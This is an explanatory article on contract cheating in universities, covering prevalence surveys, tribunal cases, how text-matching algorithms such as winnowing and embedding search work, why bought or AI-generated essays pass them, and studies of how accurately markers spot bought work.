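# Text similarity checks and outsourced work: what contract cheating shows about detecting misrepresented authorship

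## Contract cheating and the claims a submitted text carries

Contract cheating means submitting a third party's work as one's own, whether or not anyone paid for it. The third party can be an essay mill (a company that writes essays to order), a freelancer, a friend or a relative. Universities commonly screen written work with text-matching software such as Turnitin, which searches a collection of documents for wording that also appears in the submission. The software reports a similarity score, which is the share of the submission's text that matches something in the collection. A high score can expose copying, but an essay written to order is usually new, so the software has little to match and the student's claim to have written it goes unchecked.

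For *Contract cheating in UK higher education*, Medway, Roper and Gillooly (2018) invented a student called Ryan, in the last year of a management degree, and had him approach five essay mills with a 2,000-word assignment on branding. One company charged £370.50 for a first-class essay and delivered it nine days early. Turnitin gave it a similarity score of 14%, with a largest single match of 2%. An essay ordered from another company for £250 scored 24%, with a largest match of 3%. Neither score would have raised suspicion at the researchers' own universities. Ten academics who taught brand management then marked both essays, knowing only that they were helping with a study. The more expensive essay averaged 59.5 out of 100, which is a comfortable pass but well below the first-class mark Ryan had paid for.

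Nobody submitted those two essays for a real course, and two is a very small sample, but a larger purchase had much the same result. Lisa Lines, a historian at the University of New South Wales, bought 26 history essays from 13 websites. According to Times Higher Education's *Essay mills turning out high-quality essays undetected* (2016), Turnitin flagged none of the 13 undergraduate essays and found copied material in three of the 13 master's-level essays.

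### The term and its neighbours

The practice is old, but the term "contract cheating" dates from 2006, when Clarke and Lancaster used it in *Eliminating the successor to plagiarism?* for students who submit, for academic credit, work that they have paid contractors to write. They studied RentACoder, a website where customers posted programming jobs and coders bid for them. They identified 12.3% of the bid requests as contract cheating and traced them to 236 customers. Only 8.1% of those customers had posted a single request, and more than half had posted between two and seven. Clarke and Lancaster took this as a sign of habit. In a follow-up, *Assessing Contract Cheating Through Auction Sites*, Lancaster and Clarke (2007) explained that a search for shared text will not find such work because it is original.

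Later definitions tied contract cheating less closely to payment. Newton (2018), in *How Common Is Commercial Contract Cheating in Higher Education*, quotes one that he wrote with Draper the year before. It describes an arrangement between a student, a university and a third party "whose input is not permitted", and whose contribution leaves reasonable doubt about whose work the assessment represents. Newton still thinks payment matters, because it makes the act deliberate and planned in a way that a friend's excessive help may not be. Payment matters much less for detection, because an essay is new text whether a sister or a company wrote it.

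Plagiarism is the form of misconduct closest to contract cheating. Guidance for examiners from the University of Cambridge (2025) defines it as using someone else's ideas, words, data or other material without acknowledgement, and lists contract cheating separately. Read literally, this definition also covers a bought essay, and Medway and colleagues point out that some British universities do treat contract cheating as plagiarism. In practice, the two differ in whether there is an earlier text that a search could find.

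Collusion is unauthorised collaboration with another person on work that a student should do alone. It overlaps with unpaid contract cheating, and universities distinguish the two differently. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews students' complaints in England and Wales. Its *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes a case in which a panel found two offences in a single assignment, unacknowledged AI-generated material and collusion with another individual.

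The limit of permitted help is the hardest boundary to draw because it depends on the rules of the course. Proofreading may be allowed on one module and forbidden on another. In another OIA case from July 2025, a student had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, and believed the rules allowed it because English was not their first language.

### Four claims in one document

A student who hands in an essay makes at least four claims, mostly without stating them: that the wording is not copied, that the student wrote it, that the student understands it, and that its contents are true. A false claim about authorship, understanding or content is a substantive misrepresentation, whether or not the wording is copied. One of these claims can easily be false while another is true. For example, a student can study a bought essay until they understand it fully, and an honest author can get the facts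 wrong.

The University of Toronto Tribunal's *Reasons for Decision* of November 2024 describe a student who committed two offences within a month, on two parts of the same assignment. He first submitted an outline that had a 92% match on Ouriginal, a text-matching program, and received a zero. He then submitted a paper he had bought online. The teaching assistant became suspicious because the paper was on none of the set topics, used none of the required sources and seemed beyond what the student could do. The file's metadata also named someone else as its author, and the case against the paper did not rely on copied wording.

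Even a perfect match between two texts may not settle who wrote them. The OIA's *Academic misconduct* (2023) summarises a case in which two students at one institution submitted identical essays. Student A admitted to buying the essay. Student B claimed to have written it and suggested that a proofreading service had stolen and resold it. A panel found against student B, partly because the student's spoken English did not seem consistent with the essay. But the panel had not properly considered the drafts that student B had supplied, some of them in the student's first language. The OIA upheld the complaint and recommended that the institution consider the case afresh. This outcome does not establish that student B wrote the essay. The match proved that the two texts had a common origin, but only evidence such as the drafts could indicate who wrote the original.

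Checking whether a student understands the work requires a different kind of test, normally questioning the student. Here too, a finding about one claim can be used to settle another. In the Grammarly case, the university held an oral examination (a viva) and concluded that the student did not understand the work well and had not shown they wrote it. The student replied that they had forgotten some of it in the long time since submission. The OIA found the complaint justified. A poor viva is direct evidence of what someone understands on the day, but weaker evidence about authorship, because people forget their own work.

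Checking whether a submitted text's contents are true requires evidence from outside the text. Another case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* series concerned a postgraduate essay with references that appeared to be invented. The student said that they had recorded the references wrongly, and produced the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. A reader can open the sources to check whether they exist and support the essay, but needs other evidence, such as the earlier versions, to establish who wrote it.

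### Measuring a check

Any check on authorship can miss outsourced work or flag genuine work. Its sensitivity is the share of outsourced work it flags, and its specificity is the share of genuine work it leaves unflagged. If a university investigated only similarity scores above 30%, its check would have flagged neither of Ryan's two essays, so its sensitivity on them would have been zero.

A panel with a flagged essay in front of it needs another number, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged work that students really had outsourced. This depends on the check and also on the base rate, which is the share of all submissions that students had outsourced to begin with. The formula is

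$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

The top line counts the correct flags, and the bottom line counts all flags. Suppose a check has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and 20 of the 1,000 submissions it receives are outsourced. It flags 16 of the 20 outsourced submissions and 49 (5%) of the 980 honest ones. Although the check sounds accurate, about three quarters of the 65 submissions it flags are honest.

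| Base rate | Predictive value at 95% specificity | Predictive value at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6% | 24% |
| 2% | 25% | 62% |
| 8% | 58% | 87% |

*Sensitivity is 80% throughout; the figures are illustrative.*

### How common it is

So the base rate matters a great deal, and nobody knows it well. Most of the evidence comes from asking students. Newton pooled 71 samples from 65 studies, with data from 1978 to 2016, and found that 1,919 of 54,514 students (3.52%) said they had paid someone to do their work. In the samples from 2014 onwards the figure was 15.7%, which Newton extrapolated to 31 million students worldwide.

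The 15.7% figure deserves caution. Individual samples ranged from zero to more than 20%. The year of a study accounted for only about 14% of the variation between samples, and admissions of other kinds of cheating rose over the same period. Fifty of the 71 samples were convenience samples, drawn from whoever was willing to respond. Where Newton could calculate a response rate, it was 5.86%. For 38 samples, the researchers did not report telling students that their answers were anonymous. Newton argues that these weaknesses lower the reported rates, because students who have cheated have the most to fear from a survey. The direction of this bias is plausible, but its size is unknown, and a handful of recent volunteer samples still does not represent students worldwide.

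The figure also depends on how contract cheating is defined. ANZAM's *Contract Cheating A Circle of Paid and Unpaid Friends* (2019) reports about 6% for students surveyed at Australian universities and 7% for those at independent colleges, but its definition includes unpaid help.

In a later Australian study, Guy Curtis, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, and his colleagues used economist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum. This method gives a high honesty score to answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, as Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats 'the tip of the iceberg'* explains. The students knew that truthful answers would increase their reward, and about two and a half times as many admitted to cheating as under ordinary survey instructions. The team then combined three quantities, which Curtis listed in *Guy Curtis*, an interview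 with Universitas: how many students cheat, how many they think others cheat, and how many they think would admit to it.

In *1 in 10 university students getting away with online cheating*, Curtis (2021) estimates that 8 to 11% of Australian students engage in contract cheating, compared with earlier estimates of 2 to 4%. He adds that universities fail to catch more than 95% of them. The rise in admissions of cheating was measured and is hard to dismiss. But the final estimate relies partly on students' guesses about their peers, which could be too high or too low.

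These figures count students who have cheated at some point, but the base rate in the formula has to be the share of submissions that are outsourced. Suppose that 8% of students each outsource two of the forty assignments in their degree. Outsourced work then makes up 0.4% of submissions, and if the hypothetical check with 95% specificity were used, one in seventeen of its flags would be correct. If students outsource as often as Clarke and Lancaster's repeat customers appear to, the base rate is higher, but still well below the reported percentage of students who have cheated.

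### The market after ChatGPT

All of those surveys predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, and traffic to essay mills has since fallen. In *Contract Cheating Websites In Spain (2019–2024)*, Comas Forgas, Vallespir Adillón and colleagues tracked 44 Spanish sites and found that visits from ordinary search results surged during the pandemic, then declined from 2023 as AI tools spread. In *Have LLMs destroyed essay mills?*, Carrigan discusses similar data collected by Joseph Thibault, in which traffic to essay mills is down significantly but has not vanished, while traffic to AI writing services aimed at students has jumped. Carrigan suspects that parts of the industry have moved into AI, and wonders whether some customers now pay a human who gets the text from a chatbot.

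Records from the University of New South Wales are consistent with this. Proven cases of contract cheating there fell from 232 in 2023 to 132 in 2024, while recorded unauthorised use of generative AI rose by 219%, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *Did AI Kill the Contract Cheater?* (2026). Shares in Chegg, a study-help company, had dropped from a pandemic high of US$113.51 to 69 cents. Phillip Dawson, who researches assessment at Deakin University, told the newspaper that there is still room for bespoke work, which costs more and may involve a personal relationship with the writer, and that some people still outsource an entire degree.

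Web visits don't measure purchases, the number of proven cases depends on what staff look for, and Chegg also lost business when teaching returned to the classroom. Still, all three measures point in the same direction, and the price difference gives students an obvious motive.

It is harder to estimate how many students now submit AI output as their own. The largest survey, published in *Science* in May 2026, covered more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 American public research universities. Its lead author, Igor Chirikov, discussed it in an interview with Kapoor for the University of California, Berkeley. About two-thirds of the students used generative AI, and at least 9% of those users had cheated with it, or roughly 6% of all respondents. Among daily users, 26% had cheated with it, compared with 7% of monthly users. Chirikov does not know whether frequent use leads to cheating or whether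 students inclined to cheat use the tools more. He also calls the numbers conservative. The survey used an indirect method to make honest answers easier, but students still had to recognise that they had broken the rules.

The survey answers date from spring 2024. In *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* (Times Higher Education, 2026), Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell of Arizona State University argue that the answers are too old to guide current policy, because models that could handle images and reason through problems arrived during or after the data collection. They also object to the survey's wording. It asked about submitting AI-generated content as one's own, which covers an essay or a program but not looking up the answer to a multiple-choice question. That might explain why only 5% of biology students admitted to cheating. Both objections suggest that 9% is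 too low for today, but neither provides a better estimate.

Governments had meanwhile been passing laws against essay mills. California banned the sale of papers for academic credit in 1976, and 17 American states now have laws on the subject, according to the legal study *AI providers as criminal essay mills?*. New Zealand, Ireland, Australia, Austria and, in 2022, England and Wales followed with laws that mainly target those who supply or advertise the work. New Zealand caps the fine at NZ$10,000, while an Irish court can impose five years in prison. Prosecutions are rare. New Zealand seems to have used its law once, in 2014, and Carrigan cites a BBC report that officials had no record of any offence under the English law reaching a first court hearing. Australia has done more. Its regulator had blocked 40 websites by 2022 and is now suing Chegg, which denies providing a cheating service.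 Essay mills tend to present themselves as general study support, so legislators often drafted these laws broadly, and the legal study concludes that several could apply to a general-purpose chatbot even if its provider neither knew of the cheating nor intended it.

That possibility arises because an AI model resembles a hired writer in the respects that matter to text matching. It writes new text to fit the assignment, a company with a commercial motive usually provides it, and the student who submits the text makes the same false claim of authorship. But almost all students know that buying an essay is misconduct, as Newton notes, whereas rules on AI vary from course to course, and some teachers allow it even in exams. AI help also comes in degrees. Chirikov told Kapoor that a student using a grammar tool is one click away from having AI rewrite the whole piece. Finally, buying an essay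 takes planning, while a student can generate one at the last minute.

A student who hires a writer, rather than using a chatbot, also risks being reported by that writer. In 2013 another Toronto student ordered an original essay and told the company that the assignment would go through Turnitin. A freelancer who received the company's orders recognised what this one was for and sent the university the instructions and the student's own proposal, which had her name in its metadata. The student handed in an essay containing four paragraphs of the bought text and at first denied having paid for anything. The university's counsel argued that the offence would probably have gone undetected without the tip, according to the University of Toronto Tribunal's *Reasons for Decision* of 2015.

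## How text matching works and why commissioned work passes it

Text-matching programs reduce each document to a set of numbers, its fingerprints, and look only for documents that have fingerprints in common, because comparing a new essay line by line with every document in a large collection would take far too long. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues looked for near-copies among 30 million web pages from 1996. Checking every pair would have meant about a quadrillion comparisons.

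### From text to fingerprints

*Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) explains how text matching works in MOSS, a service that mainly compares students' programs but also accepts ordinary text. Commercial systems for essays may differ in detail, but they must solve the same problem.

The paper's worked example starts with a song lyric, "A do run run run, a do run run". The program first removes differences that should not count, such as spacing, punctuation and capitalization, which leaves "adorunrunrunadorunrun". It then takes every sequence of k consecutive characters, known as a k-gram. Here k is 5, which gives 17 k-grams, starting with "adoru", "dorun" and "orunr". Each overlaps the next by four characters.

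A hash function turns each run into a number. Identical runs always get the same number, and with a good function different runs almost never do. The example uses made-up values, which for the first 12 runs are:

77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50, 17, 98, 8, 88, 67, 39

The last five runs are the same as the first five, so their values are again 77, 74, 42, 17 and 98. The program can work out each hash quickly from the one before. It treats the characters as digits of a number in some base b, removes the first digit, shifts the rest along and adds the next character:

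$$H(c_2 \ldots c_{k+1}) = \bigl(H(c_1 \ldots c_k) - c_1 b^{k-1}\bigr)\, b + c_{k+1}$$

A document has almost as many hashes as characters, so an index of all of them would be much larger than the documents themselves. The program therefore keeps only some hashes, and it has to choose the same ones wherever a passage turns up. Keeping every tenth hash would fail, because one extra character at the start of a document shifts every position after it. Some earlier programs kept each hash that was divisible by a fixed number p. That rule does not depend on position, but it can leave long gaps. When Schleimer and colleagues tried it with p = 50 on half a million web pages, it kept no hashes from one stretch of more than 29,900 characters, so the program would have missed anything copied from inside that stretch.

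Their own method, winnowing, closes the gaps. The program slides a window of w consecutive hashes along one step at a time and keeps the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost if there is a tie. In the example w is 4. The first window is 77, 74, 42, 17, so the program keeps 17. That same 17 is also the smallest hash in the next two windows, so they add nothing. The fourth window is 17, 98, 50, 17, so the program keeps the later 17 as a new fingerprint. After all 14 windows the program has five fingerprints (17, 17, 8, 39 and 17) and records the position of each.

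Winnowing always finds any run of at least w + k − 1 characters that two documents share. A run of that length contains w k-grams, enough to fill a window. That window holds the same hashes in both documents, so the program picks the same smallest one from each. In the example, the guarantee begins at eight characters. With k = 50 and w = 100, the settings for the web pages, it begins at 149 characters, or roughly 30 words of English. The program never reports a match shorter than k characters, which keeps everyday phrases out of the results.

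A wider window saves storage but raises the length at which the guarantee begins. The density, meaning the share of hashes that the program can expect to keep on random data, is

$$d = \frac{2}{w+1}$$

Two neighbouring windows together cover w + 1 hashes, and the smallest of these is equally likely to be in any position. If it is in the middle, both windows select it. The later window adds a fingerprint only if the smallest hash is at one of the two ends, because it has then either just entered or just dropped out. The chance of this is 2/(w + 1), which is 1.98% for w = 100, and on the web pages the program kept 1.99%. Schleimer and colleagues also proved that any method that chooses purely by the contents of each window must keep at least 1.5/(w + 1), so there is limited room to do better.

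The program stores the fingerprints in an index that lists where each one occurs, much as a search engine's index does for words. To check a submission, it looks up the submission's fingerprints, groups the matches by document and reports the documents with the most matches. Teachers can have the program ignore matches with any text or code they gave the class to start from.

### Measuring the overlap

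Two ratios express how much a pair of documents have in common. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, defines them on overlapping runs of words, known as shingles. If S(A) is the set of different shingles in document A, and vertical bars mean the number of items in a set, then

$$\text{resemblance of } A \text{ and } B = \frac{|S(A) \cap S(B)|}{|S(A) \cup S(B)|}$$

$$\text{containment of } A \text{ in } B = \frac{|S(A) \cap S(B)|}{|S(A)|}$$

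One of Broder's examples compares "a rose is a rose is a rose" (A) with "a rose is a flower which is a rose" (B). A has three distinct three-word shingles, and B has seven, including all three of A's. The resemblance is therefore 3/7, or 43%, while the containment of A in B is 100%.

Containment suits student work better than resemblance does, because a page copied from a long book barely resembles the whole book but is fully contained in it. The similarity score in effect measures how much of a submission is contained in everything the system has collected.

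Both ratios depend on the length of the shingles. If each shingle is a single word, a document that rearranges another can have a resemblance of 100%. Longer shingles preserve more of the word order, but changing one word changes every shingle that contains it. A thoroughly reworded passage may have no shingles in common with its source.

### When copied text goes unmatched

A system can match a copied passage only if its collection includes the source and the passage keeps enough of the source's wording. Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues (2020), in *Testing of support tools for plagiarism detection*, tested 15 systems on both counts. They wrote to 63 vendors and, between November 2018 and November 2019, ran documents in eight languages through the participating vendors' systems.

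The team made the documents from Wikipedia articles, other web pages, open-access papers and student theses. They copied some passages outright, replaced words with synonyms in others, and paraphrased others by hand. They also translated Wikipedia's English article on plagiarism detection into the other languages. Because the percentages that systems report can mislead, team members read each report and scored how much of the known overlap the system had found, from 0 (a sentence or less) to 5 (all or almost all).

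| How the team altered the text | Mean of the 15 systems | Turnitin | Turnitin, Wikipedia sources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied unchanged | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Synonyms replaced | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Paraphrased by hand | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Translated | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |

*Scores out of 5. The means are averages of the scores for each system.*

Turnitin's scores show the two problems separately. It found nearly everything the team had copied from Wikipedia, but its score for copied text falls to 2.8 when the other sources are included, which suggests that many of them were missing from its collection. Even with Wikipedia, which Turnitin clearly did have, paraphrasing by hand lowered the score from 4.9 to 2.0.

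Gaps in the systems' collections showed up throughout the test. Only one system found a Czech student thesis from 2010 that was publicly available on a university's website, and none found a Slovak paper in an open-access journal. Ten systems did better on documents compiled from five sources than on documents with one, probably because a system that lacked one source could still find another. When a text had been translated, most systems could match only its list of references, and the team advises teachers to look closely at matches there. No system reached 3.75 points, the team's threshold for "useful". Turnitin was among the five rated "partially useful".

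*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes tests in which Turnitin's coverage of student theses looks especially thin. On unaltered text, its average match was 98.7% for text from Wikipedia and 84.0% for research papers, but only 5.4% for theses, apparently because it had indexed few of them. Automatic paraphrasing tools of a kind that predates ChatGPT lowered the average match to between 31% and 74%, depending on the tool and settings.

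The results for the 15 systems are now out of date. Vendors told Foltýnek and colleagues before publication that they had already dealt with various problems. Two of the five best systems, Urkund and PlagScan, have since merged into Ouriginal, according to SourceForge's software listing *Originality.AI vs Ouriginal*. Ouriginal then became part of Turnitin, and a notice above Ouriginal's *Ghostwriting services* (2022) gives 30 June 2026 as the last day of support. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which product to buy today, although a gap in a collection would still have the same effect.

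### Matching by meaning

Language models have made rewording much easier. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) describes an AI-written research proposal that corresponded closely to a published paper with a different title, whose authors confirmed the similarity. Turnitin scored 0% at finding reworded earlier work of this kind.

Newer systems try to deal with this by comparing meaning instead of wording. A language model converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then measures how close two lists are, usually by treating them as directions in space and calculating the angle between them, so two passages can match even if they have almost no words in common.

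PAN, a long-running series of text analysis competitions, brought back its plagiarism task in 2025 to test such methods. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) paired scientific articles on similar subjects and used language models to paraphrase paragraphs from one article and insert them into the other. Each system received both articles and had to find the borrowed paragraphs. A word-overlap program from 2012 found 8% of the borrowed text, while the embedding model Linq found 82%. The share of flagged text that was actually borrowed was almost the same for both, at 59% for the 2012 program and 58% for Linq.

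The embeddings found about ten times as much, but more than 40% of what Linq flagged was a false match. The task was hard partly because the two articles in each pair were already close in meaning. The organisers had also included paragraphs that a language model had reworded without borrowing anything from the other article. One embedding system, built on the Llama model, flagged these paragraphs twice as often as the borrowed ones. The competitors' own systems were better at telling them apart. Honest essays answering the same question would pose a similar problem, since they are bound to be close in meaning.

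The new methods also didn't work well on other data. Linq found only 45% of the borrowed text in PAN's 2012 test set, partly because the organisers had set Linq up to compare whole paragraphs, which suited the new articles but not the old ones. The 2012 program found 35% of the borrowed text in the same set, but 99% of what it flagged was borrowed.

In those tests, the system already had the source. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic task. Four language models wrote new papers by merging two, three or four published articles, and the systems had to find those articles in a collection of 100,000.

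The winning team searched with one sentence at a time. It combined embeddings with BM25, an established formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. On average, 85% of a paper's sources appeared in the system's first ten results, and 96% in the first hundred. BM25 alone put 58% in the first ten, compared with 45% for Linq's embeddings alone. The organisers think shared wording remained so useful because technical terms tend to survive even heavy paraphrasing. BM25 might work less well in subjects with a less specialised vocabulary.

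These figures probably overstate how well the systems work, because the organisers chose the 200 test papers partly for their recognisable traces of the sources. Every system still failed on one paper, which was about digital health tools and mental well-being, although its sources included an article on turning stories into video and another on computer vision. The organisers concluded that the model seemed to have made up the whole paper. In a second set of papers, not selected this way, more papers got low scores from every system, and the organisers were unsure whether some retained enough source material to count as plagiarism.

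Semantic matching therefore helps with one of the two problems. It can recognise a source behind new wording, and perhaps behind a translation, but only if that source exists and the system has it. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) argues that textual overlap and the detection of AI writing have become less relevant to finding disingenuous research papers.

### Work that has no source

An essay written to order has no earlier document to match, so a low similarity score is correct. The low score does not result from a gap in the collection or from disguised wording. The mistake is to then take the score as a sign that the student wrote the essay.

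Turnitin did not flag 23 of the 26 history essays bought for Lines (2016), *Ghostwriters guaranteeing grades*. The essays cost between A$166 and A$713 each, according to Times Higher Education. Lines asked for standard quality and turned down offers of premium work, according to Capstone Editing's *Universities Fail to Deal with the Newest Form of Plagiarism*. More expensive essays might have contained even less copying, but the study did not test this.

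If a university had treated every Turnitin flag as a sign of outsourcing, it would have caught 3 of these 26 essays, a sensitivity of 12%. Even that figure overstates Turnitin's ability to detect outsourcing, because it flagged the three essays for copying by their writers and would have flagged the same passages if a student had copied them unaided.

The study included no genuine student essays, so it cannot show whether honest work would have passed more often. That comparison determines how much a low score is worth. Suppose that 2% of submissions are outsourced, that 88% of these pass the check, as in Lines's sample, and that 90% of honest submissions pass too. The 2% and the 90% are invented for illustration. Among the submissions that pass, the outsourced share is

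$$\frac{0.88 \times 0.02}{0.88 \times 0.02 + 0.90 \times 0.98} \approx 0.0196$$

A low similarity score only reduces the chance that a given submission was outsourced from 2% to 1.96%, so a marker learns almost nothing from it about who wrote the work.

Text matching can expose a bought essay if the seller has sold it before. Turnitin keeps the assignments that students submit and compares new ones with them. The first buyer of a stock essay may get a low similarity score, but the next buyer's submission will match the first buyer's. The match can't show whether either student wrote the essay, which was the difficulty in the OIA's case of the two identical submissions.

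One of those students blamed theft by a proofreading service. Viper, a plagiarism checker among the 15 systems that Foltýnek and colleagues tested, once had terms that allowed something similar. Its 2016 terms said that nine months after a scan, the company would add the essay to a database for other students to use. Viper later removed this clause and told the researchers that it uses no essay without the author's explicit consent. The researchers noted that the website of its owner, All Answers Limited, gave the impression of an essay mill.

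### Programs and research papers

Commissioned programs, such as those Clarke and Lancaster found on RentACoder, pass similarity checks for the same reason commissioned essays do. Dickey (2025), in *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming*, draws on seven semesters of teaching a Purdue University course in which students solve short, contest-style problems. Similarity checks in that course both miss plagiarism and flag honest work.

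MOSS handles simple disguises such as renamed variables well, because it can treat all variable names as the same. But a short problem may have only one sensible solution, so programs written independently look alike. Dickey cites an analysis in which MOSS flagged 93% of submissions as similar on some exercises with solutions of about ten lines, though there was no evidence of cheating. A stricter threshold would not help much, since copied and independent solutions to such a problem can be practically the same.

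In experiments that Dickey reviews, ChatGPT's programs often resembled students' programs less than the students' programs resembled one another. Kattis, a platform for programming contests and courses, checks each submission at one Swedish university against every earlier submission to the service. A larger collection makes reused solutions easier to find, but it doesn't help detect a program that nobody has submitted before.

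Scientific journals face a similar problem with paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers who want publications. A similarity check can catch a manuscript that reuses wording from earlier ones, but not one that the mill has written from scratch. In either case, the check cannot show whether the named authors carried out the experiments.

### The case for text matching

Text matching is still useful. Copying from the web is easy, and the better systems are very good at finding it. A match is also unusually easy to verify, because a panel can read the two passages side by side without trusting the software. In programming courses, automatic comparison spares teachers from checking every pair of submissions, which in a class of 200 would mean 19,900 pairs.

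Text matching may also discourage copying. Schleimer and colleagues write that MOSS users say copy detection dramatically reduces plagiarism in their classes. *A Sampling-based Tool for Plagiarism Detection in Student Texts* (2012) says that using such tools makes students aware that their institution takes plagiarism seriously. That could plausibly deter copying, but the evidence from MOSS consists of teachers' impressions, without a comparison group.

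Fewer matches could also mean that some students have switched to a form of cheating that leaves none, so a fall in copying isn't evidence that more students are writing their own work. Dickey cites a study of an introductory programming course in which students moved from online solution sites to AI-generated code after the release of ChatGPT, while plagiarism as a whole increased. That change had more to do with the convenience of the new tool than with fear of detection, but it shows how quickly students can switch sources.

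According to Dickey, the makers of MOSS warn that it does not detect plagiarism by itself, because a similarity score does not show why two programs are alike. Foltýnek and colleagues take the same view of systems for essays. They prefer the name "text-matching software" to "plagiarism detection software" and insist that a person must always evaluate the report. For instance, because Wikipedia articles are copied all over the web, one borrowed passage can appear as many small matches, and a teacher who looks only at the numbers may misjudge it.

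A low score gives the marker no passages to evaluate. According to Capstone Editing, Lines's essays contained other clues: title pages with blanks for the student's details, sentences that a thesaurus had turned into nonsense, and file properties that named a different author. Finding them meant opening the file and reading the essay closely, which a marker with 200 papers and three days may not do.

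## How well markers recognise bought work

Markers look for things that a similarity score does not measure, such as whether an essay answers the question, so they may notice bought work that text matching misses. Experiments since 2016 suggest that markers often notice bought work when they know to look for it, but rarely otherwise.

### Markers who were not looking

The three academics who graded the 26 history essays Lines bought thought they were helping to check that grading was consistent. According to Capstone Editing, 11 of the 13 undergraduate essays and 7 of the 13 master's essays passed, based on the average of the three marks. Times Higher Education reported that one essay at each level earned a high distinction, the top grade. None of the graders suspected that the essays were bought, although 24 contained referencing errors and only nine followed Lines's instructions about the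 question, the sources and the referencing system.

The ten academics who marked Ryan's two branding essays for Medway and colleagues also criticised the cheaper essay for not answering the question directly and for using terms loosely, and the more expensive one for repeating itself and relying too much on textbooks. They treated these as ordinary weaknesses and marked accordingly, but disagreed about how much they mattered. Marks ranged from 40 to 75 for the cheaper essay and from 50 to 85 for the other.

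The markers were asked only for strengths, weaknesses and a mark, not who had written the essays, and they had never taught the supposed author, so this result should not be read as a detection rate of zero. In ordinary teaching, staff become suspicious without prompting. In a survey of 916 Australian academics by Harper and colleagues, two-thirds said they had come across what they thought was contract cheating, and almost 40% had done so at least five times. As Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018) point out in *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?*, nobody knows how many of those suspicions were correct, or how much bought work the same academics missed.

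### Markers who were looking

Dawson and his Deakin colleague Wendy Sutherland-Smith had already run a pilot study in which they told markers what to look for. Seven experienced markers each judged the same 20 second-year psychology assignments, six of which the researchers had bought. The markers caught 62% of the bought work and correctly identified 96% of the genuine work as genuine. The first figure is imprecise because it is based on only 42 decisions. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, is 46% to 76%. The interval for genuine work is 89% to 99%.

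Detection was much worse when the American television programme Good Morning America gave four former college admissions officers five application essays, one of them bought. None of the four identified the bought one. Dawson responded in *Don’t believe Good Morning America*, a post on the blog of CRADLE, Deakin's assessment research centre, that his own two studies covered 740 decisions, compared with the programme's 20.

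Most of those 740 come from the larger study, which had 15 markers: five from biology, four each from psychology and nutrition, and two from marketing. The researchers sent 13 websites the same instructions and marking criteria that students had received, and bought 48 assignments. Students volunteered the genuine work after their teaching had finished. Each marker judged 20 assignments, attended a three-hour workshop, and then judged 20 new ones. Each set of 20 included six bought assignments.

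For the workshop, the researchers picked four assignments from each course that had misled many markers in the first round, including at least one genuine and one bought. They did not tell the markers that these were the hardest cases. Colleagues from the same course spent 20 minutes on each assignment, debating together whether it was bought. They then learned the answer and revised their notes on what had pointed to it or misled them. In the final hour, each group drew up a shared list of indicators, which the researchers emailed to the markers before the second round.

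Sensitivity rose significantly after the workshop, from 58% to 82%. Specificity rose from 83% to 87%, but this change was not statistically significant, so the workshop may have made no difference to how often markers suspected honest students. The researchers give an interval of 77% to 88% for specificity before the workshop. At the lower end, untrained markers would wrongly suspect 23% of genuine assignments.

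For the second round, a standard calculation gives intervals of roughly 73% to 89% for sensitivity and 82% to 91% for specificity. The real uncertainty is greater because this calculation treats every decision as independent. The 48 purchases work out at six per course in each round, so markers on the same course presumably judged the same six. The 82% sensitivity would then depend on 24 bought assignments, a few of which might have been unusually easy to spot.

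The workshop may not have caused the improvement. The study had no comparison group that skipped it, so the markers may have improved through practice, or the second batch may have been easier. Results also varied a lot between subjects. The two marketing markers caught a third of the bought work before the workshop and all of it afterwards, with no false alarms. Psychology markers had a specificity of 79% before the workshop, compared with 96% in the pilot, although both groups were untrained and came from the same university and discipline. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith warn against applying their figures to any particular course.

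### What a marker's suspicion is worth

In this study, 73% of the assignments that trained markers flagged had been bought. But the researchers set the share of bought assignments at 30% to have enough of them to measure sensitivity, and few courses are likely to have that much bought work.

Suppose instead that 50 of 1,000 submissions are bought, a base rate of 5%, and that the markers are as accurate as they were after the workshop. They flag 41 of the 50 bought submissions and 13% of the 950 genuine ones, or about 124. Only 41 of the 165 flagged submissions are bought, so the predictive value falls to 25%.

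| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Predictive value, 30% bought | Predictive value, 5% bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 62% | 96% | 87% | 45% |
| Larger study, before workshop | 58% | 83% | 59% | 15% |
| Larger study, after workshop | 82% | 87% | 73% | 25% |

*The 5% column and the pilot's 87% apply the formula for positive predictive value to the measured accuracies.*

The pilot markers missed more than a third of the bought work, but if 5% of submissions were bought, their flags would be correct almost twice as often as the trained markers' flags. When most submissions are honest, the reliability of a flag depends more on how rarely markers flag honest work (specificity) than on how much bought work they catch (sensitivity). At the 0.4% rate estimated earlier, only about one in forty of the trained markers' flags would be correct.

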